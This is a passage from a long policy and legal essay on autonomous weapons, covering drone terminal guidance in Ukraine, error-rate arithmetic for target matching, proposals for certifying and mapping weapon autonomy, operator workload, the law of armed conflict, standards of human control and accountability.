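Carey also objects to approval that is only a formality. In Carey's view, an operator who approves machine-generated targets every few seconds is "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". The experiments on automation bias partly support this, although an operator with a clear picture and twenty seconds may still notice that a truck is an ambulance.

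### How autonomous the attacks are

The most common form of autonomy in these attacks seems to be terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last part of its flight. The operator finds a target on the video and marks it. The software follows the marked shape from image to image, measures how far it is from the point the drone is heading for, and corrects the course. If the video or control link fails, the drone keeps flying towards the same shape.

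Under the American definitions, a drone that locks on to a target chosen by a person is a semi-autonomous weapon. If it locks on 500 m away and flies at 30 m/s, it arrives in about 17 seconds, so the operator's information is still recent. But the software may lose the target behind smoke and lock on to a similar shape, or somebody may walk up to the target vehicle after the operator loses the link.

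Ukraine says that some of the drones it smuggled close to Russian air bases in June 2025 lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. It says the operation hit 41 aircraft. Planners had chosen the bases and the kind of target in advance, and large military aircraft parked on a military airfield are hard to confuse with anything civilian.

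Sources disagree about whether an operator picks the Hornet's targets. Dnes.bg describes the Hornet as a drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator has picked, and states that Ukraine does not fight with fully automated weapons. But according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 160 km away and use AI to direct them onto targets as they find them. A drone that works this way is an autonomous weapon under the American directive. Both accounts could be right if crews use the Hornet in different ways.

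People also mean different things by autonomy. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said it was too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons because an operator would still guide the drone to the target's area. The drone would then search for the target and identify it by itself. The expert calls this operator control, but the Department of Defense would call the weapon autonomous. The expert also warned that an error during a drone's 200 km flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

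There is no public count of how many attacks use terminal guidance and how many begin without a chosen target. Fedorov's 95% figure covers drones of every kind, including those that a pilot steers all the way. The available evidence supports the claim that software often completes attacks in Ukraine and sometimes finds the targets too, but it does not show that finding targets this way is common. The difference between the two matters because a drone flying at 100 km/h takes over an hour and a half to cover 160 km, and much can change on a road in that time.

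### The chance of a wrong match

Even a small error rate can make a wrong attack likely when a weapon examines many objects. Suppose each of the four drones sent to the forest examines 50 objects that are not targets, such as tractors, timber lorries and sheds, and the software wrongly matches 0.5% of such objects with a launcher. The probability that it handles any one object correctly is 0.995, and the probability that it handles all 200 correctly is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one wrong attack is therefore about 63%.

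If the drones examine half as many objects, the chance falls to 39%. A commander can halve the number without improving the software. A drone flying at 30 m/s with a camera that covers a strip 200 m wide searches 10 km² in just under 28 minutes, and it examines 50 objects if there are five such objects per square kilometre. Ending the search after 14 minutes would halve the number, as would sending two drones or choosing an area with half as many vehicles and buildings. The first two options also make the drones less likely to find a launcher.

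Cutting the risk to 5% would require either limiting the four drones to about ten objects between them or improving the software so that it made one mistake in about 3,900 objects instead of one in 200. The same assumptions help explain the Pentagon's doubts about LOCAAS. Over its full 160 km² search area, the weapon would examine 800 objects, and it would have a 98% chance of making a wrong match unless it found a real target first.

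The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, so one wrong match does not change the chance of another. Four drones with identical software probably break this assumption. In the extreme case, all four examine the same 50 objects and always reach the same result. The chance of any wrong attack then falls to 22%, but if one drone attacks wrongly, all four do. The average number of wrong attacks stays at about 0.9, so a commander who looks only at the 22% would underestimate the harm.

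### Carey's map of permissions

Carey proposes that commanders choose a weapon's program and map the limits on its autonomy, instead of deciding on each attack. A program is everything the weapon has to follow before the moment of attack, including the kinds of target it may engage and the rules for engaging them. Engineers would test each weapon and certify a rating for each program it can run. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and cap the autonomy allowed there for a limited period.

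In the example, the forest might be a low-risk cell with no civilians or friendly troops, where a weapon with a suitable rating could attack launchers by itself for 28 minutes. The neighbouring village has a hospital, so its ceiling would be lower, and only a weapon with a higher rating could choose targets there without an operator. The drone carries the map and a clock. If it crosses into the village or the time runs out, it switches to its most restrictive mode without needing a message.

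The idea extends kill boxes and other measures that armies already use. It would also record each cell's author, rating, start time and expiry time, so after a wrong attack investigators could examine whether the commander had classified the cell correctly and whether the weapon's rating was justified. They would learn much less from a signature on one of several hundred approvals in a night.

Carey admits that the main difficulty is keeping the map correct as the battle moves. In the example, the drones take 17 minutes to reach the forest and then search for 28, so the map has to stay accurate for about 45 minutes after launch. In that time, a person on foot can cover nearly 4 km, and a family in a car can travel much farther. The expiry time limits how old the map can get, but the drones cannot detect somebody walking into the cell unless their software also looks for people.

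A drone needs accurate navigation to stay within the boundaries, and without GPS its estimate of its own position drifts. An error of 1% of the distance flown is 300 m over the 30 km to the forest. Planners would have to keep the drones at least 300 m inside the edge of the cell, which leaves 33 of its 40 km² and reduces the number of objects the drones examine.

Searching for 28 minutes adds another 50 km of flying. If the error kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 800 m and the usable area would shrink to 22 km², although flying back and forth may cancel part of the error. If 1% is only the average error, some flights will need a wider margin. Carey would refuse to certify a weapon for a cell if the weapon's position is too uncertain for that cell. Zhluktenko says some Ukrainian drones now correct their position by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps, which should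 help wherever the ground still looks like the map.

Certification may not hold in new conditions. Suppose the 0.5% error rate is an average from tests in which a tenth of the flights were in fog, and the software wrongly matched 0.1% of objects in clear air and 4.1% in fog. With 200 objects, the chance of at least one wrong attack would be 18% on a clear day and almost 100% in fog. A certificate that required commanders to ground the drones in fog would be more useful than one that gave only the average, which doesn't show this difference.

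*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise argues that certification should show the conditions in which a system will most likely fail, and that the military and Congress should have this information before the Pentagon awards a contract. An enemy can deliberately create new conditions, for example by building decoys or covering launchers with tarpaulins. The directive requires testing against adversaries who adapt, but testers can try only the tricks they think of.

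Reviewing the cells may also take too much work. A brigade that holds 10 km of front and divides a zone 25 km deep into cells of 1 km² has 250 cells. If officers spend two minutes reviewing each cell every two hours, the reviews take 100 hours of work a day. Cells of 25 km² would cut this to four hours, but they would be much more likely to contain a farm or a road in use. Carey would welcome maps drafted by software, with people making the final designation. Officers who approve hundreds of drafted cells a day could end up approving them without judgement, which is the problem Carey wanted to solve, though they would have more time than someone deciding when a drone is seconds from its target.

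### How many drones one person can supervise

How many drones one person can supervise depends on what supervising involves. Researchers who study human control of robots estimate the number roughly by dividing the time a machine can safely go without attention by the time each intervention takes, then adding one. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can handle seven. Better autopilots let drones fly unattended for longer, so the number has risen.

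DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which held its last field experiment in November 2021, aimed to develop swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for operations in cities. Raytheon, one of the contractors, reported that one operator had controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. The operator gave orders to groups, such as to surround a building, and the software assigned the individual drones.

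Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker, who worked on the same system, examined the strain on the operator in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They estimated workload from body sensors and found that it often exceeded the overload threshold, but only briefly, and that the operator still completed the missions. This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred machines, but it is little evidence about approving attacks, since the operator did not have to judge a hundred possible targets for real weapons.

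Reported practice in Ukraine was more modest. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that units using software from the company Swarmer typically sent three drones at a time and sometimes eight, with a crew of three instead of nine. A typical mission still needed about one person per drone, because somebody has to plan the route and watch the result.

In the forest example, the operator's workload depends more on the task than on the number of drones. Looking at all 200 objects for 10 seconds each would take 33 minutes, longer than the 28-minute search, so even four drones would be too many. But if the software forwarded only its matches, the operator would see about one false match during the search, plus any real launchers. With a hundred drones, there would be about 25 false matches, roughly one a minute.

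One person could therefore check the matches of a fairly large group, as long as the links kept working. This weakens Carey's argument about attention more than the argument about jamming. The check would also have to be reliable. An operator who caught only half of the false matches would reduce the chance of a wrong attack from 63% to 39%, as much as halving the search would.

### Drones that fly with fighters

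The U.S. Air Force plans to buy more than 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and can carry missiles. Unlike the small attack drones in Ukraine, they work closely with fighters and are tasked and controlled by the same units (Breaking Defense, 2026). They should therefore often have a pilot within radio range who understands the mission.

*Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* (The War Zone, November 2022) reports that Air Force generals were willing to let software handle take-off, landing, routes, fuel planning and formation flying, but expected a person to make the final decision on lethal force for the foreseeable future. Maj. Gen. R. Scott Jobe said, "I'm not going to have this robot go out and just start shooting things". He saw no way at the time to field a drone that did that, fought effectively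 and respected American values and the law of armed conflict.

National policy does not require the Air Force to take this position. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and others often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. Work makes the same point about the directive, which sets up a process for senior officials to approve or reject new uses of autonomy. The Air Force could therefore change its position without a change in the law, and Jobe's words "right now" allow for that.

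It is less clear who should give the authorisation. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* describes a scenario in which fighters and drones are on a sweep for enemy aircraft. A command post learns that enemy jets are heading for a valuable aircraft, such as a tanker, hundreds of kilometres away. It could send the drones to protect that aircraft and leave the fighters to continue with less support. The pilot directing the drones would then no longer see what they see, so someone else would have to approve their shots, probably over a long-distance link that an enemy would try to jam.

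Keeping the drones under the pilot's control avoids that long link but adds to the pilot's work. CSIS discusses an F-35 with two drones, and also a force of ten fighters with 100 drones, or ten per pilot. It warns that pilots already struggle with the information their own aircraft produce, and that drones that cannot react to changes by themselves would make this worse. A pilot could plausibly authorise one missile shot from each of two drones, but managing ten in a fast air battle could lead to the rushed approvals that Carey criticises.

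JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power research, published a proposal to put future fighter crews "on the loop", meaning that software would propose and carry out solutions while the crew supervised and could veto them. Software could act without a person only in exceptional situations defined beforehand, such as missile defence, and for a limited time. The proposal also favours fixed rules over software that learns during a mission, because the proposals of learning software would be harder to predict.

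### Military arguments for and against wider delegation

Among military writers, Work makes the most developed case for delegation. He argues that a person has exercised enough judgement if the weapon's choice of target follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. His example is a bomb that releases 40 small warheads over a column of armoured vehicles. Each warhead picks its own vehicle and strikes within seconds, so approving every hit would take 40 operators. Work warns that a general requirement for live supervision could drive commanders back to unguided weapons, which may kill more bystanders.

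The example works for the bomb because somebody has already seen the column. The bomb covers an area of about 460 m by 150 m at its smallest. The forest in the earlier example is more than 500 times as large, and nobody has seen what the drones will find there. Work's principle requires limits of space and time but does not specify how wide they can be before the human decision loses its connection with the target. His account of LOCAAS suggests that the Pentagon thought 160 km² was too large.

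Deveraux warns that letting only the most senior leaders authorize these weapons would turn a battlefield tool into a strategic weapon. Brigades and perhaps battalions could release the less controversial ones, while a division or higher headquarters would control those that search deep in enemy territory. Carey would certify the machines, but Deveraux concentrates on certifying the people who plan for and operate them, whose training would include simulated missions. It seems sensible to do both, since a good operator cannot make up for poor testing when a weapon is flying over a forest where signals are jammed, and even a well-tested weapon can be given a carelessly prepared map.

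Deveraux also argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. This is true of every weapon, even one sent to attack any vehicle in a city for a week, so it cannot distinguish careful use from reckless use. The monograph's planning checklist is more useful. It is for staff to set engagement areas, flight paths, permitted targets and how long a weapon may operate without human contact.

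Other writers want to keep a person closer to the attack. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the National Defense University in Washington, calls for cut-offs during a mission and for means of intervention that work immediately. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expect machines to speed up observation, analysis and action, but would keep a human on the loop for the decision because it depends on experience and creativity. If armies applied these conditions strictly, they could not send weapons that search for targets into heavily jammed areas, where the case for such weapons is strongest.

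In *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence*, Hetherington (2021), an Air Force major, takes a middle position and recommends giving priority to fully autonomous munitions and to unmanned aircraft that a person supervises. That division makes some sense, because an aircraft may stay in the air for hours and carry several weapons, which gives it more chances to make a mistake, while a munition can attack only once. But the forest example involves only munitions, and its 63% comes from the amount they search.

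Wider delegation also depends on finding out how often the weapons are wrong. Deveraux proposes a mishap database modelled on the Pentagon's aviation safety database, but expects that many strikes deep in enemy territory would go unobserved. If nobody sees what the four drones hit, the database will not show whether their software wrongly matches 0.5% of objects or 5%, and at 5% a wrong attack in the forest would be almost certain.

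## What the law of armed conflict requires of people who use autonomous weapons

A commander who sends a weapon to search for targets must decide whether its attacks will be lawful before knowing what it will find. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no special rules for autonomous weapons, so the commander must apply the general rules on attacks. Most of these are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) notes that most of the treaty's rules on attacks reflect customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

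### Four duties applied to two weapons

A warship on the open sea has switched on an automatic defence that fires at incoming missiles, while an operator watches and can stop it. On land, a loitering munition with no radio link has 20 minutes to find an enemy armoured vehicle in 12 km² of fields beside a village.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, but a farm truck contributes only while soldiers are using it. Attackers must also spare combatants who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

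A missile approaching a ship is a military objective throughout its flight. The main legal danger is that the system will fire on an airliner that matches its settings. The principle of distinction protects civilians, so mistakenly firing on a friendly military jet, as the USS Gettysburg did, would not normally breach it, however serious the mistake.

Using an autonomous weapon lawfully is much harder in a village. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules worldwide, considers an attack indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or without knowing what else could trigger it. Utility trucks that soldiers have taken over are especially risky targets because fleeing families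 drive the same kinds of truck.

The protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher interpret this as enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. The presumption limits the weighing of harms described earlier for unidentified drones. A commander might fire at an object that has a 5% chance of being an attacking drone if the only other possibility is a cheap friendly one, but the same odds would not permit firing at a car that probably carries civilians.

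Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No treaty defines "excessive". Over the open sea there is usually little civilian harm to weigh, unless a merchant ship is nearby. If a tank near the village were parked against an occupied house, a commander would have to weigh the expected harm to the people inside against the military advantage of destroying the tank. The ICRC also counts indirect harm that the commander can reasonably foresee, such as a clinic losing power because of the explosion.

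The commander may not justify one strike by counting the benefits of unrelated ones. The ICRC allows the advantage of several strikes to count together only if they belong to a single attack with defined limits, such as one in which loitering munitions destroy radars to open the way to an air defence system. Strikes on two armoured vehicles that happen to be in the same fields need separate assessments.

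Precautions in attack are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets, choose the weapons and methods likely to do the least civilian harm, give warning when circumstances permit, and cancel an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. A speaker quoted by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) called taking precautions a continuous duty that can last into the attack itself. The duty falls on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to act.

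The ship's operator can cancel an engagement, at least until the interceptor is launched. The crew must also use the sensors they have. Schmitt and Thurnher consider it clearly unlawful to leave sensors switched off when civilian aircraft might be in the area and the sensors could tell them from military aircraft. Nobody can cancel the munition's attack near the village, so the ICRC would require the munition to have a reliable way to destroy or disable itself, and a backup in case that fails.

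The commander may also have to choose a different weapon. If a drone on a fibre-optic cable could attack the same vehicles with less danger to the village, the ICRC says the duty of precaution may require it. Schmitt and Thurnher oppose a ban on autonomous weapons but reach almost the same conclusion. They consider an autonomous weapon unlawful if an available human-controlled one would harm civilians less without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk.

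The fourth duty arises long before a battle, as Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) counts this among the few rules of the law of armed conflict that also apply in peacetime. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (ICRC, 2006) notes that Article 36 prescribes no procedure, and that reviewers cannot assess a weapon without considering how forces expect to use it.

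Reviewers have to separate weapons that are always unlawful from lawful weapons that somebody might misuse. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) gives the example of a rifle, which is lawful although a soldier can shoot a civilian with it. A biological weapon is unlawful even against enemy troops. Under this test, the munition that seeks vehicles could pass a review for use in an empty desert even if it could not tell a tank from a tractor. Its users would still need a way to keep it in the desert, and arguably to stop it after a set time, since few places are always free of civilians.

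This review is harder when a weapon's software changes. The ICRC wants a new review whenever an update or further learning alters how a weapon selects or attacks targets. It considers a weapon that keeps learning after launch likely to be unlawful in itself, because neither the reviewers nor the commander can predict what it will attack.

### Whether the law already requires human judgement

The ICRC goes further and argues that these duties already presuppose human judgement. Its argument has three premises:

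1. The duties fall on people, who cannot pass them to a machine.
2. Judging whether an attack is proportionate means evaluating the particular circumstances.
3. Nobody can make that evaluation too far ahead, because the circumstances change.

If all three are right, a person has to judge the attacks close enough to when they happen for the judgement to remain valid.

*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) rejects the conclusion. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that asking how much control people have distracts from whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. On this view, the law governs the attack and its expected effects, not whether a person or a program did the reasoning.

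**The duties fall on people.** The ICRC points out that states and armed groups can act only through human beings. The protocol also addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen replies that the article on precautions requires an analysis but does not say a person must do it, and that weapons may one day do it better than people. He adds that states in the UN talks have not agreed that the law requires a person to take part in selecting targets. He also quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who sees the law's focus on humans as merely a product of its history.

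The ICRC seems right that a person must hold the duty, since a court cannot punish a program. But a person can use a machine to fulfil a duty and still hold it, just as a company's directors remain answerable for accounts that software adds up. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, and Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the people who launch or program a weapon remain fully responsible. The remaining dispute is whether judging an attack to be lawful can ever be one of those technical tasks.

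**Proportionality must be judged in context.** Armed forces already use a standard procedure to estimate civilian harm from a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likely number of people inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to programming something similar into a weapon. Military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on how the war is going. Destroying a headquarters at the cost of five civilian lives may be proportionate early in a war and excessive once the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that machines will soon be able to assess military advantage reliably by themselves.

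They propose that a person set a limit on civilian deaths beforehand. The weapon might attack a tank only if it calculates that the attack would kill no more than one civilian, a figure they think would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If destroying one tank is not worth any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, the commander does not use the weapon. They add that the law requires commanders to be reasonable, not perfect, and that it would be wrong to demand more of machines.

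A preset limit on civilian deaths preserves human judgement, but it works only if the weapon can detect the civilians nearby. Suppose a weapon is set to attack a tank only if it detects no more than one civilian near it. If three civilians are standing there and the weapon's camera detects each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it will detect one or none about 10% of the time, and the weapon will attack. If the three are inside a house, the camera will detect none of them and the weapon will always attack. The commander therefore has to judge what the weapon cannot detect as well as how many deaths are acceptable.

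**Attackers cannot evaluate an attack too far ahead.** The ICRC argues that a change in circumstances may invalidate a judgement made at launch, especially near towns. A critic could reply that commanders have always judged attacks in advance. The law assesses proportionality by what the attacker could reasonably expect, not by the result. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths, but 15 people die. The attack is still lawful if five deaths would not have been excessive.

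But the loitering munition's user has more to predict than an attacker who fires a cruise missile at a bridge, because the user does not know which target the munition will hit. How long a prediction remains good depends on the place. On an empty stretch of ocean, a weapon's setting to fire at supersonic missiles could remain sound all day. Beside the village, a family driving at 30 km/h can travel 10 km in the munition's 20 minutes, so a commander who saw empty fields at launch knows little about who is there at the end. The ICRC does not set a maximum time, and any single figure would probably suit one of these cases badly.

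The ICRC's solution is to treat each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the commander must be satisfied that any strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. No weapon could meet this requirement if "any" included every conceivable error, because even software that wrongly matches one object in 3,900 could hit a tractor. The requirement makes sense only for strikes that a commander could reasonably foresee. Limited in that way, it is fairly close to Schmitt and Thurnher's standard of reasonableness.

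The three premises therefore make a good case for human judgement before launch, and for limits on time and area that keep that judgement valid. They do not show that a person must approve every strike, and the ICRC does not claim that they do. Jensen's reading of the text is stronger, since the protocol never forbids a machine to do the analysis. But a person has to weigh military advantage until a machine can, so his argument mainly concerns future weapons.

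In *Beyond the Ban*, Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller call the two sides in this wider debate "techno-pessimists" and "techno-optimists", and ask how well human soldiers comply with the law. The answer matters because a ban could lead to more deaths if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the Black Hawk and Vincennes shootdowns as evidence that human judgement can be less reliable than technical data, though a few accidents cannot show whether people or machines err more often.

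### Three standards for the human role

Governments and campaigners have tried to express the necessary human role in a phrase. There are three main candidates.

| Standard | Who proposed it | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The campaign group Article 36, in 2013 | A person's control must be real and must cover individual attacks | How much control is enough, and what counts as one attack |
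| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The U.S. Department of Defense, in 2012 | The human role may vary with the weapon and the mission | Who decides what is appropriate |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The chair of the UN expert group, in drafts from 2024 | Both judgement and control, adjusted to the circumstances | Which circumstances need which level |

Judgement is different from control. An officer who carefully plans where a weapon will search exercises judgement, but has no control if nobody can recall the weapon. An operator with a stop button has control, but little basis for judgement without information about the target. American officials have generally preferred the term "judgement", which allows for weapons that nobody can recall.

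The British group Article 36 is named after the article on weapon reviews in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It coined the phrase "meaningful human control" because it feared that governments would describe people as "in control" when they merely approved a computer's suggestions. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and users who have accurate information, can intervene in time and are accountable.

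Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wanted a definition that armies could apply. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) proposes that operators must make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have the support of proper testing and training. Horowitz and Scharre warned against a standard strict enough to rule out weapons that armies have used for decades without controversy. Under their definition, the commander near the village could have meaningful control without any link to the munition, if recent surveillance showed that only military vehicles were in the fields.

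*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for control, neither of which requires a live operator. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must also be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands both its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects. Having a live operator is not sufficient either. A munition that attacks an ambulance because its software recognises only the shape of a vehicle fails the first condition even if somebody is watching.

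This account helps explain why a human signature can be worthless, but a commander would find the account hard to use. Engineers can measure how often software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, but it is much less clear how they would measure whether a system responds to moral reasons in general.

Diplomats have used vaguer language. According to the ICRC, the UN expert group affirmed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. In 2022, 70 states spoke of "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" combines words that different governments favoured, which may help them agree. But a government that trusts its testing and one that wants an operator to watch every attack could both accept it. Anews reports that the expert group's mandate now runs through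 2028 and that the legal status of any text is still undecided.

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, which presents its 2021 position, recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, partly so that people could exercise judgement and control over "a specific attack". Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed this combination of prohibitions and limits as significant. The 2026 paper keeps the combination but would restrict the permitted weapons to places without civilians, which the 2021 position had offered only as an example of a possible limit.

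These limits give a clearer answer for the two weapons than any of the phrases. The ship's defence would meet them as long as it fired only at missiles, no civilians were nearby and an operator supervised it. The munition could search the fields for tanks only if civilians stayed out of them, which would be hard to ensure close to a village. Commanders may object that the rule would prohibit many attacks that are now lawful, since existing law permits some risk to civilians. The ICRC is asking for a new treaty as well as interpreting the existing one.

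### Ekelhof's argument from targeting practice

All three phrases can give the impression that one person has control. The researcher Merel Ekelhof spoke with more than fifty military practitioners and attended targeting courses and exercises. She concluded in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that control over a planned NATO air attack is spread across many people and stages, and that most of these stages come well before anyone releases a weapon.

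NATO's political leaders approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supply depots. The joint force commander turns their aims into military tasks. Analysts then study how the enemy's systems work, which can take months, and other staff check the intelligence, the legality of attacking and the risk to civilians. The commander approves a prioritised list of targets at a meeting with legal and other advisers. Planners match each target with a weapon and estimate the civilian harm, and the unit that will attack repeats many of these checks in more detail. Afterwards, staff assess the result and use that assessment in the next plan.

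In this process, people "select" a target long before a pilot or a missile finds it. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90% of targeting. If analysts rely on a program to choose what goes on the target list, a rule that requires a person to press the button could still leave most of the important decisions to software. Ekelhof recommends that the debate focus on autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, she also suggested that "meaningful human control" may not be the best way to describe the human role.

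CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that human control at the trigger alone would not adequately protect civilians, and recommended safeguards in targeting, policy and testing. Roorda argued in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) that in many situations forces could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks by themselves, if people followed steps like NATO's and decided when and how to use each weapon. The British government told the UN talks in 2019 that control comes from the cumulative effect of safeguards throughout a weapon's life.

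The argument works less well for a weapon that finds its own targets. NATO's staff can check the intelligence on a particular radar station because they know where it is. Near the village, they can approve a type of vehicle and an area of fields, but they cannot check the particular vehicle that the munition will find. Even excellent checks on the type may not reveal that a farmer has bought an old army carrier. The argument also does not cover the ship. Ekelhof leaves out self-defence systems because crews have no time for a full targeting process.

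Software has also spread into the earlier stages since she wrote. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, describes Israeli databases that use AI to track and update thousands of targets, and an American system, Maven, that manages and can automate parts of the work. RUSI says the organisational and human side of targeting has received far less attention. If analysts, lawyers and the commander all rely on the same database, all six stages of review may miss the same error, much as two classifiers trained on the same data make the same mistakes.

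### Who answers for an unforeseen attack

When many people share control of a weapon, they also share the blame if something goes wrong. Suppose the munition beside the village hits a minibus and kills the passengers, although the order was lawful and nobody wanted this to happen. Critics call the difficulty of holding anyone responsible the accountability gap. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, listed the erosion of accountability among the main dangers of these weapons.

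A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but this rule does not cover a munition's actions, because a munition cannot commit a crime. States owe compensation for violations by their armed forces even if no individual is guilty. Who is responsible for the strike on the minibus therefore depends on why the munition hit it.

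| Cause | Who could answer |
|---|---|
| The commander knew that minibuses would cross the fields and did not care | The commander, possibly for a war crime, and the state |
| A staff officer carelessly entered the wrong boundary | The officer, probably through military discipline, and the state if this breached the duty of precaution |
| The manufacturer hid tests in which the software confused minibuses with armoured vehicles | The company and its managers, if national law allows a case against them |
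| Everyone acted reasonably and the software made a rare error | Perhaps nobody, though the state may choose to pay the families |

Only the last row shows a true gap, and the same gap exists for ordinary weapons. Queguiner, writing about precautions in attack, explains that the rules use flexible terms because mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable. A careful pilot who bombs the minibus after an honest mistake may not be guilty of anything either.

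In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers or commanders for the choices of a sufficiently autonomous machine, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for deaths.

On the ICRC's reading of the law, a commander who launches a weapon without being able to understand and predict its effects is like someone firing blind, and has already broken the law. The commander is at fault for the launch, so nobody has to find fault with the machine's choice. A commander who can predict that the weapon will rarely err, and judges the risk acceptable, has made a decision that a court can examine. Sparrow's argument therefore applies best to machines so unpredictable that no commander could lawfully use them.

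An error also cannot remain unforeseen indefinitely. If the munition hits a minibus, a commander who sends another munition with the same software the next day knows about the danger, or would know after a proper investigation. This may make later attacks easier to judge than a series of mistakes by different pilots, but only once someone has discovered the error.

The practical problem is often that too many people are partly responsible. An engineer, a tester, a reviewer, an intelligence officer and a commander may each have made a small mistake that would have done no harm alone, and each can blame the others. Carey wrote for the Lieber Institute that a gap in responsibility appears when armies fail to identify which human decisions carry it. His map of permissions is one way to record those decisions.

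### The moral objection to being killed by a machine

Some people would object to these weapons even if they complied with every legal duty and someone was always held accountable for the results. A workshop report from the 2022 Council of Delegates, a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, raised the concern that sensors and software would effectively replace human decisions about life and death. On this view, anyone who decides to kill should at least recognise the victim as a human being and be able to refuse, which a machine matching a shape with a profile cannot do. The objection concerns how the decision is made, so it applies to the killing of soldiers as well as civilians and would remain even if the weapons made fewer errors.

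L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises an ICRC ethics meeting where participants discussed the loss of human agency, the loss of human dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. They asked whether these concerns could have legal force through the Martens Clause, which protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can prohibit by itself. The ICRC's 2026 paper on the law sets the clause and the ethical concerns aside, so its legal argument does not depend on them.

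One reply to this objection is that war has long been impersonal. A gunner who fires at a map reference 15 km away never sees the people there. Defenders of the objection can answer that somebody decided to attack the people at that place, whereas the munition's commander decided only to attack whatever matched its target profile. That difference is real, though perhaps small to the people being attacked. Most states have also banned anti-personnel mines, which their victims also set off, but mainly because the mines killed civilians rather than because such deaths are undignified.

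Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that robots would lack the compassion that can stop soldiers from killing civilians, and that a dictator could use them without fear that they would refuse. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that emotions have also driven soldiers to commit massacres, from Rwanda to the Balkans. Both are right about people, but refusing an order and losing control in anger are different risks. A machine could remove the risk of killing in anger in a disciplined army and still be useful to a dictator because it would not refuse orders.

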